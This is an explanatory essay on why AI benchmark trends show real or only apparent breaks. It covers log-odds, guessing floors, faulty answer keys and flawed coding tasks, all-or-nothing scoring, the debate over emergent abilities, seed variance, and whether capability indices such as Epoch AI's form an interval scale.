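# Real and apparent breaks in AI benchmark trends: saturation, choice of axis and regime change

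## Bounded scores, log-odds and what counts as a break

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Researchers plot these scores against release dates to track progress. When the trend jumps, steepens or flattens, forecasters need to know whether AI progress has really changed pace or only appears to have. Misleading changes can easily arise because scores are bounded, unlike the abilities they reflect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at each bound. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. The later OpenAI models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019.

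Most published trends follow only the frontier series, the minority of models that set a new best score on release. Developers can raise scores with more training compute, the computation used to build a model, or more inference compute, the computation the finished model uses to work on a task. Reasoning models, which are trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, use a lot of inference compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, dates the first of these models (o1-mini and o1-preview) to September 2024, and its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links reasoning models to a speed-up in three of the four capability measures it examines.

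### The logistic curve and log-odds

The standard model of a bounded score is the logistic curve, or sigmoid:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here z can be any number, and σ(z) rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. The curve is steepest at z = 0, where it passes one half. Taking the log-odds of the score reverses the function and gives back z. A score p has odds of p/(1−p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a score of 88.1% has odds of about 7.4 and log-odds of 2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and a score that climbs along a logistic curve becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds.

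Suppose the log-odds of the best score on a benchmark rise by exactly 1 each year, from −4 to 4. The odds of a right answer then grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

| Year | Log-odds | Score (%) | Gain on the year before (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8 | |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 |
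| 7 | 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2 | 2.9 |

The yearly gain rises from 3 points to 23 and falls back to 3, although the underlying pace of improvement hasn't changed. An analyst who saw only the scores could find two breaks. Breaks are commonly summarized by the slope ratio, which is the pace of progress after a chosen date divided by the pace before it. With the date at year 2, scores rise by 5.1 points a year before it and by 20.4 points a year over the next three years, a slope ratio of 4. With the date at year 5, the pace falls from 20.4 points a year over the previous three years to 8.4 over the next three, a ratio of about 0.4. In log-odds, both ratios are exactly 1. Forecasts from raw scores have the same problem, since a straight line through years 3 to 5 reaches 119% by year 7.

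The logistic curve puts the largest gains at 50%, but other S-curves can put them elsewhere. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how AI agents' scores rise as they gain experience in a task environment, compares several S-curves by the score at which growth peaks, with the logarithm of elapsed time on the horizontal axis. A peak near half of the maximum score fits the logistic, one near 37% points to the Gompertz curve and one near 63% to the Weibull. With either of the other two curves, the gains in the table's last column would still peak partway up the scale, but at a different score. There is also some direct evidence that benchmark scores follow S-curves. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits a sigmoid to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the models' loss (their error at predicting text, which falls as compute grows) on the horizontal axis. It cites the familiar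 pattern of slow gains, fast gains and saturation as a reason to expect sigmoids on other benchmarks too.

Two widely used measures of AI progress build on the same curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Each model's figure is its latent capability, which cannot be observed directly and is estimated from scores with a statistical model. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Epoch AI treats only relative changes in slope as meaningful. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a model's chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where h is the model's horizon, t is the length of the task and β sets how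 quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

### Jumps, slope changes and gradual curvature

A claimed break can be a jump, a slope change or gradual curvature. A jump is a sudden shift in level, after which the old pace may resume. A slope change is a sudden shift in pace. Gradual curvature is a slow change in pace with no particular date.

Medical statisticians have a standard equation for the two sudden shapes, which they use in what they call interrupted time series. Travis-Lumer, Goldberg and Levine (2022), in *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis*, write the expected value of a measurement Y at time t as

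β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·X + β₃·(t − t*)·X

where X is 0 before the date t* and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ is the earlier pace, β₂ is the size of the jump and β₃ is the slope change, so the slope ratio is (β₁ + β₃)/β₁. Setting X to 0 throughout extends the old trend past the break and yields a counterfactual, the course that Y would have taken had nothing happened. Their worked case, monthly deaths in Israel from 2001 to 2021, uses a version of the equation for counts. Deaths from March 2020 onwards ran 11% above the counterfactual, with a confidence interval of 4% to 18%. Yet neither the jump nor the slope change was statistically distinguishable from zero when taken alone. Data can establish that a series left its old course and still leave the shape of the departure open.

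*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research project AI Impacts, looked for jumps across the history of technology and measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, and the jump is 95 years. By this measure, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. Land speed records changed slope without a jump. Their growth went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a linear trend through all of them. Superconductors showed both a jump and a change in slope. In 1987, one compound raised the highest known superconducting temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly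 gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

Gradual curvature is harder to identify, because a gradual curve and a sudden break can both describe the same points. If one assumes linear or exponential growth, the largest Royal Navy ships between 1637 and 1876 show eleven jumps of at least ten years' progress in tonnage and six in displacement. AI Impacts finds none if it assumes a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. A series that is flat and then steep raises the same problem, because it could be one exponential or two straight lines. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves such choices to the researcher's judgement, but suggests, as rules of thumb, favouring an exponential in ambiguous cases and recognising a new, faster trend only from its third point.

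That last rule suits AI data well because a frontier series moves only when a model beats the record, so it climbs in steps even when the underlying improvement is smooth. To count as a break, a jump has to be clearly larger than the usual step, and one unusually good model is weak evidence that the pace has changed.

### Where a change of pace can come from

For a single benchmark, the formula behind the ECI is

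s = σ(α(C − D))

where s is the score, C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The logistic curve serves here as the link function, the assumed curve that turns latent capability into an expected score. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Let capability in turn depend on compute and on the date, C = g(x, t), where x is the logarithm of compute and t is time. Time stands in for whatever improves at a given amount of compute, chiefly algorithms and data. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the chain rule then gives the pace at which the score rises:

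ds/dt = α · s(1−s) · [g_x · x′(t) + g_t]

The slope α is a property of the benchmark and stays constant unless the benchmark changes. If a test's questions are all about equally difficult, its slope is steep, and scores rise from low to high over a small gain in capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If capability rose by ten points a year, that would take about three and a half years on WeirdML and sixteen months on ARC-AGI.

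The factor s(1−s) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and less than 0.05 at 95%. In the nine-year example, changes in this factor produced the whole rise and fall of the yearly gains. The factor also affects how precisely a score measures capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this effect for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, using the ECI formula plus random noise. A score of 50% would place a model at an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The margin is about five times as wide at 95%, where s(1−s) is about one-fifth as large. The calculation probably overstates the loss of precision, because it assumes equal noise everywhere on the curve and, according to the post, real scores scatter less near the ends.

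The bracket holds the growth rate of capability. Its first term multiplies g_x, the capability that an extra unit of log compute adds with methods held fixed, by x′(t), the rate at which developers increase log compute. The second term, g_t, is the capability that better methods add in a year at constant compute. Ho and colleagues estimate a simple version of g, in which capability equals k·log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, and get an average of 0.168. On their scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods contributed about 0.30 of this, equivalent to needing only about one sixth as much training compute each year for the same capability. The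 remaining 0.25 or so came from compute, equivalent to multiplying training compute by about four and a half each year. This split is rough, since k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations and the contribution of methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

An observed change of pace can therefore have three quite different causes:

- The score moves to a steeper or flatter part of the curve. This is an artifact, an apparent break that comes from the score's bounds, the scale, the axis or the choice of data.
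- Inputs grow faster, so that x′(t) rises. Models do improve sooner, but each unit of compute buys what it bought before.
- The function g changes. This is a regime change, a lasting change in how much capability given inputs yield or in how fast methods improve.

Converting scores into capability deals with the first cause, provided that the link function is right, but it does not separate the other two. Under the estimates above, doubling the growth rate of log compute would make capability rise by about 0.80 units a year, while doubling the contribution of methods instead would make it rise by about 0.85. The slope ratio is about 1.5 in both cases, so they look the same on a plot of capability against time, and telling them apart requires data on compute.

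Reasoning models make the accounting harder because inference compute is also an input, so x needs a second component with its own slope. A model that works longer on each question uses more of this input, and its training may also let it gain more from each unit. One release can therefore change both the inputs and the function g. Ho and colleagues describe reasoning models as a notable algorithmic improvement and a "paradigm shift", but also warn that scores often depend heavily on how much inference compute an evaluator allows.

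Even for training compute alone, g_x and g_t are hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 88% of the gains in training efficiency it measures, in logarithmic terms, came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Such a change keeps producing gains for years after its discovery, as compute budgets grow, and on a plot against time those later gains would look like the result of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens the usual estimate of algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the economic growth left over after accounting for measured inputs. It rejects the conventional model, in which capability is algorithmic quality times training compute, because progress so far has favoured large scales. In the extreme case it considers, better algorithms add capability only while there is enough training compute to use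 them.

Progress in methods also depends on inputs. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the time horizon as a function of training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor, which grows with the compute that laboratories use for experiments. They leave out research labour, an assumption they call plausible and make mainly to keep the model simple. If they are right, a surge in spending would first raise x′(t) and then, through more experiments, g_t. The rise in g_t would count as a regime change for as long as it lasted, even though a larger budget caused it rather than a new kind of model.

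## How floors, ceilings and scoring rules bend a steady trend

Converting scores to log-odds straightens a steady trend only if the scores follow a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, and few benchmarks do. Lucky guesses raise the bottom of the curve, faulty questions lower the top, strict marking delays the rise, and an uneven mix of questions can bend the middle. The resulting breaks appear in log-odds as well as in percentages.

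### Guessing floors

On a test with four options per question, such as MMLU, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Suppose a model knows a share σ(z) of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then

guess + (1 − guess)·σ(z)

where "guess" is the score from guessing alone. With a floor of 25%, abilities of z = −4, −2, 0 and 2 give scores of 26.3%, 33.9%, 62.5% and 91.1%. An analyst who ignored guessing would calculate log-odds of −1.03, −0.67, 0.51 and 2.32. Three equal steps in ability would then look like gains of 0.36, 1.18 and 1.81, a fivefold speed-up.

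The standard correction rescales the score to the range that a model can actually cover:

(raw − guess)/(max − guess)

Here "max" is the highest attainable score. Epoch AI applies this formula to WeirdML in its study of acceleration, using the benchmark's own values for both limits and setting negative results to zero. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses it with a maximum of 100% and measures the floor by training ten very small models and averaging their scores.

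Measuring a benchmark's floor is safer than assuming it equals chance, because some models score below chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly reset copies of a small open model and retrained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model can climb from 0% to 25% on such a test just by learning to pick an option.

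The correction cannot recover progress that is smaller than the noise near the floor. On a 500-question test, a score near 25% has a standard error of about two points, and the model at z = −4 is only 1.3 points above the floor. Krajewski and colleagues exclude runs within five points of chance when they fit trends for extrapolation, because those scores vary too much. The first reliable point on a plot of corrected scores may therefore come long after the ability began to improve.

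### Faulty questions and the real ceiling

A good model loses a mark when a question's answer key is wrong or a programming task's tests reject correct programs. If one question in ten has such a fault, the highest attainable score is 90%, and a model of ability z scores 0.9·σ(z).

| Ability z | Score (%) | Naive log-odds | Gain in naive log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | −0.20 | |
| 2 | 79.3 | 1.34 | 1.54 |
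| 4 | 88.4 | 2.03 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 89.8 | 2.17 | 0.14 |

Ability rises by 2 each time, but the gain in log-odds shrinks to less than a tenth of its first value. Naive log-odds cannot exceed 2.20, the value for a score of 90%, however able the models become.

Dividing the scores by 0.9 restores the equal steps, but the result is very sensitive to the assumed ceiling. If the analyst assumes 92%, the three gains are 1.87, 1.37 and 0.50, which still look like a slowdown. If the analyst assumes 89%, the first two gains are 2.08 and 2.86, which look like a speed-up, and the last model scores above the assumed maximum. Analysts have to estimate the ceiling by checking the questions. They can't safely estimate it from the trend, because a real slowdown also makes scores level off.

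For exam-style benchmarks, such checks usually find modest error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors and a practical ceiling of about 96% for ArabicMMLU, a similar test in Arabic. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor checked 612 answer keys from medical benchmarks, and 125 of its objections survived a second review. Removing those questions raised the score of each of twelve models by two to three points and left their ranking almost unchanged. Faulty questions can therefore distort the trend in scores even when the ranking is sound.

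Coding benchmarks have larger problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repairs, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had material flaws, mostly tests that demanded a particular implementation or checked for features that the description left out. These flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, which suggests a ceiling near 84%. The six-month gain in log-odds is 0.35 if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%, but 1.25 if it is 83.6%.

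That correction assumes that no model passes a flawed task, which is false. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning used knowledge of the software's later release notes to supply a parameter that the task never mentioned. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some original fixes or details of task descriptions. The models' training data had included benchmark material, a problem called contamination. If those 31 tasks all belong to the flawed 82 and count as passable, the ceiling rises to about 90% and the corrected gain falls to 0.59. The benchmark's slowdown was at least partly an artifact, but we can't determine the true pace from these data.

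OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on whose 731 public tasks the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing that benchmark too, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check put the share at 27.4%, and a panel of software engineers put it at 34.1%. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so the best model must have passed many of them. One reason is that some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Because lenient tests raise the floor and overly strict ones lower the ceiling, their net effect on scores can't be judged from the share of broken tasks alone.

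In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks on which leading models seemed to struggle. On the three that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures and attributed four to model errors. The rest came from faulty questions or faulty grading, such as a program that gave no credit for a correct formula in a different algebraic form.

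The cleanest comparison is on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, because the grading method stayed the same. After the reviewers repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped one, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a set of research-style problems, the same model had a published score of 32.3%. With the original wording but new reference solutions and grading, it scored 82.6% on the 56 problems the reviewers examined. After repairs, it scored 87.5% on the remaining 54. Most of the difference on CritPt therefore came from the reference solutions and grading rather than badly written questions.

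The result for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, needs more caution. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the question set shrank from 202 to 116. The physicists reviewed only questions that this model had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Removing faulty questions that a model failed tends to raise its score, while faulty questions that it happened to pass stay in.

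Harder benchmarks also tend to have higher error rates, partly because developers who keep the items that current models fail also keep the mislabelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces some benchmark errors to older datasets that developers had reused without checking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 to its expert-written test, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A chart that joined scores from before and after such an update could show a jump caused by the corrections rather than by a new model.

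Audit figures are easy to misread because auditors often check only suspicious questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found wrong answer keys in 23.8% of the 998 cybersecurity questions it checked in detail. These 998 were questions on which models had tended to agree on a different answer from the key, so the error rate for the benchmarks as a whole is probably much lower. An analyst who subtracted 23.8% from 100% would set the ceiling far too low, and correcting scores for that ceiling would make a steady trend appear to accelerate.

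### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tasks take several steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, a repair counts only if it passes all the tests. If a task has L steps and a model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for L = 20.

| Accuracy per step (%) | Log-odds per step | Tasks completed (%) | Log-odds of completion |
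|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.39 | 1 | −4.45 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 12 | −1.98 |
| 95 | 2.94 | 36 | −0.58 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 82 | 1.50 |

Accuracy per step rises by 10, 5 and 4 points, while the completion rate rises by 11, 24 and 46. A reader who saw only the completion rate would conclude that models could barely do the tasks at first and then improved rapidly.

In log-odds the same data bend the other way, so steady improvement on each step looks like a slowdown on the whole task. Each one-unit gain in the log-odds of completing a step adds about 3.1 units to the log-odds of completing the task at first, then 1.9 and finally 1.3. For a task of L steps, each completed with probability p, the multiplier is L(1−p)/(1−p^L), which falls towards 1 as p approaches 100%. The size of either effect depends on the assumption that errors are independent, which fails if a model notices and repairs its own mistakes.

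A pass mark on a continuous quantity distorts a steady trend even more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that grows in proportion to the logarithm of a model's size. If the benchmark records only whether that score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size.

### Mixtures of easy and hard questions

So far, every question has been equally difficult. Suppose instead that a benchmark mixes easy questions, which a model answers correctly with probability σ(z + 4), and hard ones, which it answers correctly with probability σ(z − 4). The next table gives the overall score for two such mixtures.

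| Ability z | Half easy, half hard (%) | 80% easy, 20% hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| −4 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| −2 | 44.2 | 70.5 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 78.9 |
| 2 | 55.8 | 82.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 94.0 | 97.6 |

When half the questions are easy and half are hard, the score rises quickly, stalls around 50% while the models have mastered the easy questions but not yet the hard ones, and then rises again. An analyst could report this as a slowdown followed by a breakthrough. The other mixture produces a steep climb to 70% and then a long, slow rise. Converting the scores to log-odds does not remove the plateau in either column, because neither curve is a single logistic.

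An analyst with data only up to z = 2 could easily mistake the lopsided curve for one with a ceiling just above 80%. But the hard questions are sound, and later models answer them. Results for individual questions help to tell the two cases apart, because models should eventually solve a hard question but will keep failing one with a wrong answer key. Item response theory uses such results to estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model.

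### The dispute over emergent abilities

The study of "emergent abilities" made the effect of scoring on trends a major controversy. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted scores against training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. On short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations, after which their scores rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

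A flat stretch in benchmark scores can mislead. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later scored above chance without a major change of architecture.

Wei and colleagues noted that requiring an exact match could disguise gradual improvement, and found that on six of their tasks the probability of the right answer was already increasing while the scores were still flat. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the sharp rises, because these also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

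A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the scoring rule was the main cause. If a model's accuracy on each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) improves smoothly with size, a metric that requires a whole string of tokens to be right will rise sharply, as in the 20-step example. Small test sets make the rise look sharper still, because a model with a true accuracy of one in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

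The main test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. Four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact-match accuracy, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased when answers were four or five digits long. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the correct one, and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept exact-match scoring but generated many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

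"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities one researcher compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the sharp rises disappeared when the paper replaced that grade with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

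Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately made small image networks appear to show emergence. The networks improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen threshold. This demonstrates that a metric can produce a break, but not that metrics produced every reported break. The researchers explicitly leave room for real emergent abilities.

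Critics questioned both the scope of the result and the statistic behind the BIG-Bench count. That statistic divides the total gain across a series of models by the size of a typical step between them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The statistic is only 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although the last step is plainly a jump. The survey also lists some tasks as still discontinuous, including modular arithmetic and transcription from the phonetic alphabet.

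Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) posed a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve benchmarks. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the loss during a model's main training, instead of model size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and two versions of a mathematics test), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Models of all three sizes followed the same curve.

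Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics, the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning any right ones. A smooth metric can therefore improve even when the ability being tested has not.

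The result is also less dramatic than the word "emergence" suggests, because the curve is flat up to the threshold and then slopes upward, which is a change in slope rather than a jump. The result is strong evidence against the view that scoring explains every break, although it covers only two benchmarks under smooth metrics and models much smaller than those at the frontier.

### Random seeds and the predictability of scores

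Most studies of scale train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial values and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, as some models succeeded and others failed almost completely. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. With only one model at each size, the same task could show a sudden breakthrough if one run landed in the upper cluster, or a smooth trend with a different seed.

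Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in the MMLU experiment with the partly reset model. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training mix, 80 copies of the model split into one group with accuracy near 0% and another at or above 25%. When that share was above 20%, all the copies performed around chance or better. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule did not create them.

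These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Individual models do differ sharply, but the chance of success can change smoothly. The addition experiment still showed one abrupt change, because no model below a minimum size succeeded and the successful cluster appeared suddenly at that size. The experiments used small models, and it is unknown how much the luck of a single run matters for the largest ones.

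Benchmark scores are often hard to forecast from smaller models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or rose suddenly. The results also depended on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, moved up and down with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

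Krajewski and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with 130 training runs at Apple, on models of up to 17 billion parameters. With a fixed ratio of training data to model size, they describe the score Q, after correcting for guessing, as a function of training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted scores for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, against 2.5 for a more flexible formula that allows a break in the trend. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a mathematics test. A steady curve thus predicted slightly better on average than one with a break, though the flexible formula won on six of the twelve benchmarks.

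Plotted against the logarithm of compute, their formula is a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises fastest near a score of 37%. If scores follow this curve and log compute grows steadily, log-odds rise only a third as fast at a score of 95% as at 5%. An analyst using log-odds would see a slowdown that comes entirely from assuming the wrong S-curve. If accuracy per step follows the formula, all-or-nothing scoring that requires L correct steps multiplies A by L. This moves the curve to higher compute without changing its shape, so scores take off later but no more sharply than for a single step.

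A difference in controls helps reconcile the two studies. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe closely, while Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different data and tested in different ways. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it. It also cites evidence that pre-training loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the training data stay the same. A frontier series lacks this control because successive record-holders often come from different laboratories and were trained on different data.

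## Whether the vertical scale has meaningful units

Correcting scores for guessing, faulty questions and strict marking isn't enough to show that progress sped up. The scores must also be on an interval scale, so that equal distances stand for equal amounts of progress. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so we can say that a room warmed faster in the second hour than in the first. Finishing positions in a race form only an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them.

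Epoch AI treats its index as an interval scale. According to its *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress. But benchmark scores establish the order of models much more firmly than the distances between them. If a latent scale C ranks the models correctly, so does h(C) for any strictly increasing function h, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer either scale. The table shows five yearly record-holders on a scale C and on two relabelled versions of it.

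| Year | C | Gain | √C | Gain | ln C | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | | 0.00 | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2.77 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3.22 | 0.45 |

The order of the models is the same on all three scales, but progress speeds up on C, stays steady on √C and slows down on ln C.

### What survives a relabelling

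Some features of a trend don't depend on the choice of scale. Let h be smooth, with a positive slope h′ everywhere. By the chain rule, the pace of progress on the relabelled scale is

h′(C) · C′(t)

and the rate at which that pace changes is

h′(C) · C″(t) + h″(C) · C′(t)²

The term with C″ has the same sign as the acceleration on the original scale. The term with h″ comes from the bend in the relabelling and can be large enough to reverse the sign, as it does in the last column of the table. So whether gradual curvature counts as acceleration depends on the scale.

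At a sharp slope change, by contrast, the ratio of the two slopes is C′(after)/C′(before) on every smooth scale. Capability is the same just before and just after the break, so h′(C) has the same value on both sides and cancels when one slope is divided by the other. A jump in level also remains a jump, because a strictly increasing function keeps two separate levels apart, but its size can change. If one release raises both the level and the pace, h′ takes different values on the two sides, so the slope ratio is no longer exactly the same on every scale.

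This result holds only at the break itself. Suppose capability rises steadily from 1 to 4 over three years, then steadily from 4 to 10 over the next three, so the pace doubles. The next table compares the average pace after the break with that before it, over three lengths of time.

| Time on each side of the break | Ratio on C | Ratio on ln C | Ratio on C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 2.00 | 0.66 | 5.60 |
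| One year | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.86 |
| One month | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.06 |

Over three years, taking logarithms of the scores turns a doubling of pace into a slowdown of a third, while squaring them nearly triples the ratio of the new pace to the old. Lines fitted over long windows are distorted in the same way. Short windows avoid this, but a frontier series has only a few models a year, so a month on either side of a break may contain no new record.

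An analyst can at least work out how distorted a scale would have to be to account for a break. On the relabelled scale, the ratio of the rate after the break to the rate before it equals the original ratio multiplied by the average of h′ over the levels after the break and divided by its average over the levels before. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 for non-reasoning models. To make those rates equal, a relabelling would have to make a point in the reasoning models' range worth less than half as much, on average, as a point in the other range, which would take more than a mild curve in the scale.

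Comparisons along the time axis are even safer. If one laboratory reaches every level of capability eight months after another, the lag is eight months on any scale that keeps the levels in the same order, because changing the scale doesn't change when each laboratory reached each level.

The requirement that h be smooth matters because a scale can itself have a corner. If an index joins two tests and its units change size at the join, steady progress across that point will look like a sharp change in slope.

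### How Epoch AI builds its index

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty). A common extension adds a slope for each question. The ECI formula, s = σ(α(C − D)), is this extended version with a whole benchmark in place of a question and a percentage score in place of a right or wrong answer. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They note a drawback, which is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

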